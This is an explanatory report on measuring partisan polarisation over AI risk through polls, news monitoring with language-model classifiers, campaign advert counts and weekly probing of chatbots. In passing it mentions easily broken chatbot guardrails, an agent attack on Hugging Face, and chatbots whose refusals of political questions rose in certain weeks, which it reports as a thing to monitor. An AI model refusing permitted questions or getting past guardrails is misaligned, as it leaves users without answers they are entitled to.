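In a 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, used neutral wording to ask about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it. No respondents saw a version with partisan wording, so the poll can't show whether the neutral wording affected support.

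To find out, a researcher would assign the two sentences at random and compare support within each party. The number of Republicans needed for each version is approximately

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where p is the expected level of support and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The other two numbers set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. With p at 50% and d at 5 points, n is about 1,570. A typical national poll includes only a few hundred Republicans, so it would probably miss an effect of this size.

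### Neutral wording and false balance

Neutral wording removes signals about which side a reader should join. Writers can use it without treating every claim as equally likely, which is false balance, or understating a danger.

Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey, published in 2018, in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A neutral sentence would give that figure and the survey's age. "Some experts fear extinction, while others say AI is safe" would be false balance, because the typical researcher held neither view. "AI may bring long-term challenges" would make the claim almost meaningless, and "Scientists warn that AI will kill us all" would exaggerate it.

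Technical terms can soften claims by accident. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that "misalignment" can be a euphemism for harms. It also objects to calling bias and discrimination "near-term", because those harms will last and the label makes people who study them sound short-sighted.

Presenting both sides is often right when the question is what to do. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a survey group at the University of Maryland, showed people arguments for and against each AI policy before asking for their opinion. Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* reports that both Republicans and Democrats still supported government regulation. A campaigner can admit that audits cost money and may delay useful products without pretending that the evidence about the dangers is evenly divided.

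### One survey and years of argument

In nearly all these experiments, people read one message, usually with no distractions, and answered questions minutes later. Outside an experiment, a message has to reach people first. If it moves readers by 5 points but only one voter in ten sees it, opinion among all voters shifts by half a point. Opposition from a president can reach most voters within days and continue for years.

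The effects of a message also fade. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) tested competing messages delivered at different times. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. Good wording in 2026 would therefore offer little protection against a hostile campaign in 2028 unless someone kept repeating it.

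Opinions may not lead to action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that, in other fields, effects on attitudes don't always match effects on behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered to run from August to November 2026, comes somewhat closer to measuring behaviour by asking participants to divide $100 among four organisations after thinking about a particular part of their identity.

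Field experiments are the best remedy, and one climate campaign had modest success. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising*, tested a month of online videos in two competitive congressional districts, with a sample of 1,600. The messengers included Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, and a retired general. Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans rose by several percentage points. The gain is worthwhile for a month of adverts, but small compared with the 49-point gap in climate worry that Gallup found in 2017.

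## How automated monitoring of public discourse works

Careful wording and well-chosen messengers help most before the parties divide, so campaigners would benefit from early warning of a split. Polls can show a split only after voters have moved. Discourse monitoring tracks what politicians and journalists say, which may change sooner. A basic system collects articles, transcripts or posts, sorts them with a language model and counts the results each week. It can be cheap to run, but its numbers are easy to misread because a new paywall or a faulty classifier can produce the same trend as a real change in what people say.

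### Choosing sources

Each kind of source captures some people and misses others.

| Source | Whose words it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Online news archives | Journalists and the people they quote | Most articles behind paywalls |
| Broadcast transcripts | Presenters and their guests | Pictures and tone of voice |
| Congressional Record | Members of Congress in debate | Interviews and rallies |
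| Archives of political adverts | Campaigns and their funders | Any medium that has no archive |
| Social media | Politicians, activists and some voters | Private groups and people who don't post |

Monitoring of public discourse should include television. Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues (2025) report in *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news* that Americans get roughly five times as much news from television as from all online sources combined. For their own study, they divided ten years of news from six stations into 13.4 million segments.

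Online articles are easier to collect, but a sample can still lose most of its articles before analysis. Allaham and colleagues used GDELT, a free index of online news from around the world, to find articles about AI from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It returned 921,057 links. To remove press-release services and sites that only republish other people's news, they kept only outlets listed by Media Cloud, a research project that catalogues news sources. That left 178,172 links. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of these articles (17.5%) because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online. The sample therefore represents free news much better than paywalled news.

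### Selecting items and removing duplicates

Most systems begin with keywords. Allaham and colleagues searched the New York Times for "A.I." and "artificial intelligence" and picked out the most frequent relevant phrases in the results, which gave them 31 keywords. They added nine more from 2,724 articles about AI incidents. Keyword lists go out of date. One from 2024 might not include the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence". When analysts add a keyword, they have to search the older articles for it too, or the count will jump on the day they add it.

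A keyword can also appear in an article about something else. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, kept only stories that mentioned the virus at least three times, which cut their sample by about half, from 13,820 stories to 6,985.

Duplicates are a problem because many newspapers print the same agency reports. If 150 papers carry one AP story, a simple count records it as 150 separate decisions about how to describe AI. Software can find copies by cutting each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measuring how many runs two articles share. An analyst studying how journalists frame a subject should keep one copy of each story, and one who is also estimating how many people may have seen it should record how many outlets ran it.

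### Sorting statements with a language model

Suppose an article says, "Senator Jane Smith, a Republican, said Congress should require safety tests so that terrorists can't use AI to build biological weapons." A language model could label the topic as safety testing, the frame as national security, the speaker as a Republican politician and the stance as support. It should label each statement separately, because the next paragraph may quote a Democrat who opposes the tests. Its instructions also have to specify which policy the stance refers to, since Smith could support tests and still oppose an AI treaty.

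In *Mapping the discourse of climate change in four western countries*, Grundmann and Scott (2026) sort the people and organisations in climate news into types, such as politicians and scientists, and count them whether an article quotes them or only mentions them. This method can measure prominence but not stance, because an article can mention Trump without giving his opinion.

Allaham and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, three tasks. It first picked out articles that described an effect of AI on people or society. It then summarised every harm in those articles, producing 36,793 short descriptions. Finally, it put each harm into one of seven risk categories, or into "other" if none fitted. Without an "other" option, a model has to put harms that fit no category into a wrong one.

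Language models can also filter news for a human reader. For *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions telling models what makes a story newsworthy, such as impact and timeliness. They tested the instructions on articles about how newsrooms use AI, then ran the best model on live news for a week. It extracted 274 examples of AI use from 89 articles. A typical daily run took 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents.

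A reporter who covers the subject then checked a random 20 of the 274 examples. Four were duplicates from different articles about the same thing, which the model couldn't detect because it read one article at a time. The reporter gave high ratings to only half of the examples the model rated highly, and the model missed half of the reporter's favourites. Still, three of the examples were both important and new to the reporter. The filter could save someone a lot of reading, but a person would have to choose what to act on.

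### Checking the labels against people

Before trusting a model's labels, analysts need people to label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The people also have to agree with each other. Simple agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. If two coders each mark 90% of articles "no stance", they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

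kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agree on 85% of articles, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When three of the researchers in the Hagar study rated newsworthiness, kappa between pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.29. No model could score well on that question, because there was hardly a right answer to match. Agreement should be much higher on questions such as "Is the speaker a Republican?"

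Allaham and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant articles the model found with the share of its finds that were correct. Out of a perfect score of 1, GPT-4o scored 0.82 at identifying articles that describe an effect of AI and 0.90 at sorting harms into categories. But an F1 score doesn't show whether the model finds too much or too little. In the 300 articles that people checked, 77% described an effect of AI, whereas GPT-4o found one in only 67% of the full set. The margin of error on a sample of 300 is about 5 points, so the model probably missed some.

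### Tracking change

A weekly count of AI articles rises when newspapers publish more of everything, so analysts usually divide it by the total number of articles. *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which drew on 26 million front-page articles from 172 outlets, reports that the disease accounted for about a quarter of front-page news between January and October 2020. Analysts can compare such shares across subjects and months.

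National averages can hide a local or narrow dispute. *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic* therefore measures differences in language separately by region, period and topic (lockdowns, masks and vaccines). A monitor of AI discourse could likewise separate safety tests, data centres and children's chatbots, so that a party split over data centres is not mistaken for a split over AI risk.

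### Politicians and scientists in the news

One simple measure of politicisation compares how often politicians and scientists appear in stories about an issue. In *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, Chinn, Hart and Soroka call an issue more politicised when political actors feature more in the coverage, a narrower meaning than public dispute. They applied the measure to about 62,000 articles from 11 American newspapers, according to the University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*. Scientists appeared more often than politicians until the 2000s, when politicians overtook them.

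The software searches for words on a list. The general list for politicians includes "Republican", "conservative", "Democrat" and "liberal", and the one for scientists includes "scientist", "research" and "professor". For COVID-19, Hart and colleagues added names such as Trump, Pelosi and Fauci, and terms such as "White House" and "doctor". Matching words this way produces errors, such as counting "a conservative estimate" as a mention of a Republican.

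The choice of list made little difference to the newspaper results, but it changed the television results. On network news, politicians and scientists appeared about equally often when counted with the general list, but scientists appeared more often when counted with the longer one. Monitoring AI coverage would also require a list of company executives, who appear in it constantly but are neither politicians nor independent scientists.

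A high count of politicians doesn't mean that they disagree. A story about the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar cooperating on the testing bill would raise the count. The count also rises whenever a government has to act. *Politics overwhelms science in the Covid-19 pandemic* (Crabu, Giardullo and colleagues, 2021) found that politics was dominant in eight Italian newspapers too in the first half of 2020.

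### The language around each party

To find out whether coverage of the two parties differs, the same researchers compared the words that appear near each party's name. They took passages (200 words long for COVID-19) that mention Republicans or Democrats but not both. They deleted party names and first names so that the names couldn't create a difference, then ran a program called Wordfish.

Wordfish is a program that places passages on a line according to the words in them, without any information about party. Passages with similar vocabulary end up close together, and words that some passages use much more than others have the most influence. *Learning from climate change news* measures polarisation as the distance between the average position of Republican passages and that of Democratic ones. It reports that this distance was fairly steady in climate news until 2011 and then grew.

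This method's weakness is that the main difference in vocabulary may have little to do with opinions. Hart and colleagues found that in COVID-19 news, the difference came largely from who held which office. Republicans appeared as members of the federal government and Democrats as state governors, so the words near their names differed even where their policies didn't. Similarly, when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, words like "hearing" and "subpoena" will appear more often near their names in AI coverage, and the measured distance between the parties could grow without any new disagreement about AI. Analysts can guard against this by checking which words separate the two groups before they report a trend.

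### How much one phrase reveals

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, take a different approach. They imagine an observer who knows how often each party uses every phrase, hears a politician say one phrase, and has to judge which party the politician belongs to. The observer starts out thinking that either party is equally likely. Partisanship is the probability that this observer will, on average, assign to the speaker's true party:

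π = ½ Σ qᴿ × ρ + ½ Σ qᴰ × (1 − ρ), where ρ = qᴿ ÷ (qᴿ + qᴰ)

Here qᴿ is a given phrase's share of all the phrases Republicans use, and qᴰ is its share for Democrats. The symbol ρ is the probability the observer assigns to the speaker being a Republican after hearing the phrase, and Σ is the sum over all phrases.

Suppose there are only two phrases. Republicans say "AI leadership" 60% of the time and "AI safety" 40% of the time, and Democrats do the reverse. An observer who hears "AI leadership" thinks there is a 60% chance that the speaker is a Republican, and after "AI safety" a 40% chance. So:

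π = ½ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) + ½ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.52

A value of 0.5 would mean that the parties speak identically, and 1 would mean that every phrase reveals the speaker's party. The result here is only 0.52, even though the parties differ by 20 points on both phrases. But small differences add up quickly, so an observer who heard 11 phrases and chose the party that most of them pointed to would be right about 75% of the time.

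Gentzkow and colleagues applied the measure to speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016, using a vocabulary of more than 500,000 two-word phrases. In the 1870s, an observer could have identified a speaker's party from a one-minute speech 54% of the time. The figure had risen only to 57% by 1990, but it reached 73% by 2007–2009. Most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same subject, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", rather than choosing different subjects.

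With so many phrases, chance alone makes the parties look different. If both parties use the same two phrases equally often, and a researcher records only one phrase from each party, the recorded phrases will differ half the time and match half the time. The formula gives 1 when they differ and 0.5 when they match, so its average is 0.75, although the true value is 0.5. In the real data this error was so large that uncorrected methods showed no more partisanship today than in the past.

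One way to reduce it is to judge each speaker's phrases only by how other speakers use them, so that a senator's personal habits don't count as evidence about the party. The other is to use a statistical model that assumes a phrase has no link to party unless the data clearly show one. This model can also allow for region, because a Southern expression might otherwise look like a Republican one. To check the result, the researchers assigned speakers to parties at random and reran the analysis, which should give about 0.5 if the method is sound.

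Members of Congress have said far less about AI than about taxes. A monitor with only a few hundred speeches on AI would label many phrases "Republican" or "Democratic" that neither party actually favors.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the same measure to see how easily a viewer could recognise a television station from its words on a given topic. The three broadcast networks were hard to tell apart. The difference between cable and broadcast news started at about 0.54 and grew over the decade, with Fox News moving furthest. They acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish between covering a different part of a story and describing the same part differently.

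Parties can also use different language to support the same policy. If Republicans supported AI tests for "national security" and Democrats supported them for "public safety", the measure of language difference would be high even though both parties would vote for the same bill. Determining whether AI risk is becoming partisan therefore requires the stance labels as well.

### When classifier errors create a gap

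Two numbers describe how a classifier goes wrong. Sensitivity is the share of relevant articles that it finds, and specificity is the share of irrelevant articles that it correctly leaves out. Together with the true share of relevant articles, they determine what a monitor will report:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Turning this around gives a correction:

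true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 12% of articles as about loss of control. The true share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 ÷ 0.80, or 8.75%. The classifier overstates the share because most articles are irrelevant, and the 5% of those it wrongly labels outnumber the relevant articles it misses.

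An error that affects all outlets equally may not matter much when comparing them, but an error that differs by political leaning can bias the comparison. For example, a classifier might confuse complaints about "woke" chatbots, which appear mostly in right-leaning outlets, with warnings about AI safety. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 articles from each side, exactly 10% of each set is about loss of control. The classifier's sensitivity is 85% for both, but its specificity is 95% for left-leaning outlets and 90% for right-leaning ones.

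| | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Articles really about loss of control | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, found by the classifier | 85 | 85 |
| Other articles labelled by mistake | 45 | 90 |
| Share the monitor reports | 13% | 17.5% |

The monitor shows a 4.5-point gap where none exists, and more than half of the articles it flags in right-leaning outlets are false positives. Correcting each group's rate with that group's own specificity brings both rates back to 10%.

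The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample that people have checked. If the specificity of 95% was estimated from 100 irrelevant articles, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 91% and 99%. An observed share of 12% would then imply a true share of anywhere from 4% to 13%. Checking 1,000 articles would narrow this range a lot, but take many hours.

A random sample may also contain very few articles from one of the groups being compared. Of the 12,385 articles with harms that Allaham and colleagues analysed, about 460 came from right-leaning US outlets. If the 300 harms that people checked were spread evenly across the articles, only about 11 came from those outlets, too few to show whether GPT-4o made more mistakes on their articles. The finding that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets emphasise different risks may well be right, since some of the gaps are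 large. A better check would draw the same number of items from each group.

### How much warning did COVID-19 allow?

COVID-19 is a good test of early warning because it was new, so neither party had a settled position on it at first. In *Elusive consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) collected all 30,887 posts about the disease that members of Congress sent on Twitter from 17 January to 31 March 2020. They then trained software to identify the sender's party from a post's text and date. The easier this was, the more polarised they considered the parties' language.

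*Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19*, a university news release (Grabmeier, 2020), reports that the software correctly identified the sender's party 76% of the time. That is only 12 percentage points better than guessing "Democrat" every time, because Democrats sent 64% of the posts. The change in accuracy from week to week is more informative than the overall figure.

| Date in 2020 | Event or finding |
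|---|---|
| 17 January | A member of Congress first posts about the disease |
| First full week after that | The software can hardly tell the parties apart |
| Week of 9 February | Party differences in posts reach their peak |
| 6 to 13 March | Mentions of politicians in newspaper stories rise sharply |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency |
| Late March | Party differences in posts grow again during the debate over economic aid |

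Party differences peaked about three weeks after the first post, almost four weeks before politicians began to feature heavily in newspaper coverage and nearly five weeks before the national emergency. The posts differed in content as well as wording. Democrats used the word "health" in 26% of their posts and Republicans in 15%, while Republicans talked more about China and compared the pandemic to a war. *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021) also found clear party differences in the tone of members' posts.

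Monitoring newspapers would have given much less warning. Hart and colleagues found a clear difference in the language around the two parties in March, the first month they could measure, and it didn't change significantly in April or May. Before March, at most 10% of daily stories focused on the disease, which was too little text for their method. The number of politicians in newspaper stories did jump visibly, but only in the week that ended with the emergency declaration. There was no such jump on network television.

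Politicians' own posts therefore look like the better early signal. But a live system would have struggled to match the researchers' result, because in the second week of February it would have had about three weeks of posts to learn from, whereas they had eleven. Party differences also shrank slightly in early and mid-March before growing again, so people watching at the time might have concluded that the danger had passed. The study came out that summer.

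Neither study shows how long the warning came before voters divided. Surveys had found a partisan gap among the American public by mid-April at the latest, as Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) noted at the time in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*. They found agreement across the parties in Canada, among both politicians and the public. A useful monitor would have to give a warning in a case like the American one and no warning in a case like Canada's, and a single pandemic in two countries is very little evidence for calibrating it.

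AI would be harder to monitor in one respect, because politicians have argued about it for years, leaving no clear starting point. Someone would have to decide what level of difference is normal before looking for a rise above it.

### Missing sources and new models

A monitoring system can report a change in coverage when only its sources have changed. Suppose 40% of AI articles in right-leaning outlets concern misuse, compared with 20% in left-leaning ones. A system that collects 100 articles a month from the right and 300 from the left will report an overall figure of 25%. If half of the left-leaning articles then disappear behind a paywall, the figure rises to 28%, although the coverage has not changed. Analysts can avoid this by reporting each group separately, or by following a fixed set of outlets and noting when one drops out.

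Some gaps are harder to fix. Much of the argument that shapes opinion takes place in podcasts, on talk radio and in private chats. Newspaper monitoring would have caught Kennedy's podcast remarks about the hepatitis B vaccine only if a newspaper reported them. Software can transcribe podcasts, but researchers cannot see private chats. Twitter, now X, also ended free access to its data in 2023, so repeating the COVID-19 study for AI would cost much more. Researchers need to search for adverts by funder as well as by keyword, because the AI industry's super PACs ran adverts in 2026 that never mentioned AI.

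Changing the language model can change the results as much as changing the sources. Hagar and colleagues gave five OpenAI models the same instructions and 20 articles, in which people had found 75 examples of newsrooms using AI.

| Model | Correct examples found | False examples | Total a monitor would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 7 | 79 |
| o4-mini | 65 | 2 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 11 | 76 |
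| GPT-5 | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 7 | 58 |

A monitor that switched from GPT-4o to o3 would have reported 36% more examples from the same articles. GPT-5, the newest of the five models, invented or misread the most examples, so upgrading doesn't always make the labels more accurate. The same model can also give different answers to a repeated question.

Companies withdraw old models, so a monitor that runs for years will eventually have to switch to a new one. The safest way is to run the old and new models on the same few months of articles, check both against the hand-labelled sample, and then relabel the older articles with the new model. Analysts who use an open-weight model, which they can download and keep, can choose when to switch.

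### False alarms

A system that follows four topics in five kinds of source tracks 20 measures. Suppose each measure triggers an alarm when its weekly change is larger than chance alone would produce in 95% of weeks. If the measures are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in any week is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and there will be about 52 false alarms a year. A real partisan split over AI risk might happen once in several years. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, or would publicise a false one.

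The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of measures, so that each of the 20 triggers an alarm only for a change that would occur by chance in 0.25% of weeks. This cuts false alarms to between two and three a year, but a real, gradual split takes longer to detect. Choosing three or four main measures in advance allows a less strict threshold for each and stops analysts from searching through 20 graphs for one that fits what they already suspected.

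Some alarms will reflect a real change in the numbers but not the cause they are meant to detect. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, any sensible monitor should have recorded a surge of AI coverage, but more coverage doesn't mean that opinion has split along party lines. Someone has to read a sample of the articles or posts behind each alarm before anyone acts on it.

Waiting for a second week of unusual results also removes many false alarms, but fewer than it would if the weeks were independent, because a single news story can distort the figures for two weeks. In February 2020, waiting the extra week would have cut the lead over the newspapers from almost four weeks to almost three.

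## What monitoring shows about AI, and how communicators can use it

Researchers have measured how American news outlets covered AI risks up to October 2024, and several organisations counted campaign adverts about data centres and technology companies in 2026. Even before Trump's second term, outlets on the left and right often meant different things when they warned about misuse or bias. Both parties ran adverts attacking data centres, but by the general election Democrats were paying for most of the attacks and aiming many at Republicans. Most of this material concerns subjects other than AI risk, so campaigners have to interpret it carefully.

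### AI risks in the news, 2022 to 2024

Allaham and colleagues took their seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. For the political comparison, they used 7,893 American articles from 69 outlets and took each outlet's leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose fact-checkers rate news sources. About 12% of the articles came from left outlets, 53% from left-centre, 6% from outlets rated least biased, 23% from right-centre and 6% from right. An article could describe several harms, so the shares below overlap.

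| Harm | Share of articles in left outlets | Share of articles in right outlets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% | 7 points |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% | 11 points |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% | 11 points |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | 1 point |

The sample has about 970 articles from left outlets and 460 from right ones, so each of the three larger gaps has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. The real uncertainty is greater because articles from the same outlet tend to be similar. The gap on misuse is the least certain of the three.

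Coverage also didn't change steadily from left to right. Right-centre outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other group, in 40.2% of their articles. Combining the two left groups and the two right groups gives about 37% on each side, so a simple left-right comparison would miss the 11-point gap between the two ends.

The bigger difference is in what right and left outlets meant by misuse. In right outlets, it often meant that a government or company was using AI to promote left-wing views. Articles warned of efforts to "make AI woke" or to remove conservative opinion from the internet. In left outlets, it often meant AI that spread far-right propaganda or false claims of voter fraud, and very few articles mentioned AI that could advise terrorists on biological weapons. The 43% share for misuse therefore doesn't show that conservative readers were hearing about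 engineered pathogens.

Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination more than left-leaning outlets did. They complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a woman who was wrongly arrested while eight months pregnant because of a facial recognition error. A law requiring audits for "bias" might attract supporters from both sides who wanted the auditors to look for opposite things.

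The category closest to AI risk covers safety failures and limitations of AI systems, and about 20% of the American articles mentioned it. Allaham and colleagues saw no politicised language in this coverage, but they judged this by reading examples and didn't measure it as they did the share of articles. Left outlets concentrated on weaknesses in current products, such as chatbot guardrails that users can easily break, while right outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, including loss of control and human extinction. This is encouraging for anyone who wants conservatives to take AI risk seriously, since the outlets they read were already describing it in 2024.

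All these results come from a sample of mostly free news, so conservative newspapers behind paywalls may differ from the right outlets in it. The articles also predate Vance's speech in Paris and Trump's description of AI warnings as a "hoax", either of which could have changed how right outlets write about loss of control. Allaham and colleagues published the results in October 2025, a year after the last article, which is too late for an early warning.

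The same team used different categories in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Existential risks ranked fifth of six, behind societal, legal, content and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. Coverage again varied with the outlets' political leaning. Analysts who wanted to track coverage of AI risk over time would need to keep one set of categories, because "existential risks" and "safety failures" cover different articles.

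Evidence from Britain suggests that such differences between left- and right-leaning outlets can fade or depend on the method used to study them. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed privacy and discrimination. A later study of British headlines found no strong polarisation.

### Campaign adverts in 2026

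Campaign adverts are a more recent source, and they show what politicians think will win votes. Two counts that at first seem to conflict both use data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that the parties spent nearly equal amounts from January to August. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) found that Democrats had spent five times as much as Republicans in the general election. A third count, *The AI Election* (2026), comes from Tech Oversight, a campaign group that wants tighter control of technology companies. Its staff searched television and radio captions and online advert archives for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online".

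| Count | What it covers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Adverts mentioning data centres in races for governor, House and Senate, January to August | Over $21 million, 127 adverts | Over $22 million, 67 adverts |
| Otterbein and Thompson | Adverts about data centres in the general election | $140 million | $28 million |
| Tech Oversight | Adverts with a wider set of technology phrases in federal races and races for governor, 1 July to 30 October | 125 campaigns | 28 campaigns |

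The counts in the first two rows cover different elections, so they don't establish that the issue became partisan in about two months, though part of the change may be real. NPR's period included many primaries, in which candidates compete with members of their own party, and more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia. The general election count also included at least one state legislative race. A fair comparison would follow the same kinds of race in the same states.

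The parties' positions were also much closer than their spending. In NPR's sample, both parties mostly argued that data centres get too many tax breaks and raise electricity bills. In Florida, an advert for the Republican Byron Donalds promised protection from data centres that "jack up utility rates", and one for the Democrat David Crowley in Wisconsin made much the same promise. When Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact for adverts that made an openly positive case for data centres, the firm couldn't identify any. The parties' spending probably differed partly because Democrats felt stronger on the issue.

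Despite agreement on the complaint, Democrats used it against Republicans. According to Tech Oversight, the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Adverts linked Republican candidates to Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and tax breaks for technology companies. This issue bundling could lead Republican voters to hear criticism of AI companies as criticism of their party, even if they dislike data centres too.

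Each party's spending on data centre adverts varies so much from place to place that a national total can mislead. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing. In one state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, the two parties spent about the same amount, more than $4 million in total.

Tech Oversight's method may also exaggerate the party difference. Its staff couldn't search Google's archive by keyword, so they looked up advertisers by name, and the outside groups they name as priorities, End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, mostly support Democrats. They argue that any adverts they missed only strengthen their results. That is true of the total, but the four-to-one ratio would shrink if most of the missing adverts were Republican.

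None of these counts measures adverts about AI risk. Tech Oversight saw some candidates warn about AI's dangers, but "AI" isn't among its listed search terms. Counts of data centre adverts also differ widely. In early September, MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) gave AdImpact's total as $7.6 million for 15,000 television airings. Two days later, NPR reported more than $45 million from the same firm. The smaller figure may cover a narrower set of adverts. Later that month, Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reported an Absecon Group analysis in which more than 700 candidates had run digital adverts on the subject. Communicators who quote any of these figures should say which adverts and dates it covers.

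### Adverts that never mention AI

Keyword searches miss adverts that don't mention AI directly. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes one that Leading the Future's network released in December 2025 for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas. It referred to "promoting American technology investment" and beating China.

Transformer's campaign finance tracker avoids this problem by adding up what AI-focused super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, whatever their adverts are about. By 6 November it showed $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side, according to Gage. The groups' own totals are larger. Public First said it had put more than $63 million into the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains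 After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Spending on state races may explain part of the difference, because the federal commission doesn't cover them.

The tracker labels these committees "pro-safety" or "pro-innovation". Gage objects that the labels hide factions, since "pro-safety" covers both people worried about catastrophe and populists who mainly oppose the power of technology companies. A campaigner who relies on the labels could therefore overestimate how much money went into warnings about AI risk.

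Advertising is also weak evidence of what voters cared about when they voted. The Center for AI Safety says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as government corruption and the cost of living.

### What chatbots tell people

Some of the public conversation about AI now takes place between people and chatbots. In a March 2026 poll, 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics, even if only rarely. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) proposes asking chatbots the same questions every day or week and saving the answers. If nobody records the answers at the time, researchers can't find out later what a chatbot would have said.

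One-off tests miss a lot because chatbots change constantly. A company can adjust a model or its standing instructions without announcing it, and a chatbot that searches the web may answer differently when the websites it finds change. The same model can behave differently inside another product, where separate filters screen questions and answers. Many chatbots also store facts about their users, so two people may get different answers to the same question on the same day.

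Metaxa and Engler run a system called AI Watchman, which asks AI models about hundreds of social topics each week. Its early results suggest that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, refused more questions about Israel in August 2025. A month later, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more questions about abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion drugs, and its refusal rate returned to normal the following week. Metaxa and Engler caution that these results can't prove what caused the changes.

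Small changes can easily be due to chance. Suppose a chatbot refuses a question about AI regulation 5 times out of 100 in one week and 12 times out of 100 in the next. The increase is 7 percentage points, but its margin of error is almost 8, so the monitor should repeat the test before anyone accuses the company of censorship.

Monitoring would be especially useful for questions about AI, because the companies that make the chatbots have a stake in the answers. Each week, analysts could ask several chatbots whether people might lose control of advanced AI and whether the law should require safety tests, then check whether each chatbot gives estimates from researchers, refuses to answer or describes a dispute between Democrats and Republicans.

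Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness" in its models, and Google's chatbot has recently tended to present both sides of political questions, according to an analysis that Metaxa and Engler cite. If companies start to treat AI risk as a partisan topic, their chatbots may present it that way to millions of people, including people who had never thought of it as partisan.

### From a reading to a decision

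A number is useful to a communicator only if it could change what they do. The table gives some examples.

| Signal | Check | Possible response | Reason to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety term appears mainly beside one party's politicians | Remove copied stories and read what each politician says about it | Brief politicians in the other party and describe the danger in plain words | One party has introduced a bill that uses the term |
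| One party buys most of the adverts about AI companies | Compare the same races and dates, and label each advert's position | Offer the other party's candidates a policy they could support | Both parties' adverts take the same position |
| Right-leaning outlets connect AI safety with censorship | See whether the articles concern chatbot bias or dangerous capabilities | Explain that safety tests don't judge political opinions, if the bill's tests don't | Few people read the articles, and a reply would spread the claim |
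| A chatbot starts refusing questions about an AI bill | Repeat the question many times and try other chatbots | Publish the saved answers and ask the company to explain | The change disappears within a week |

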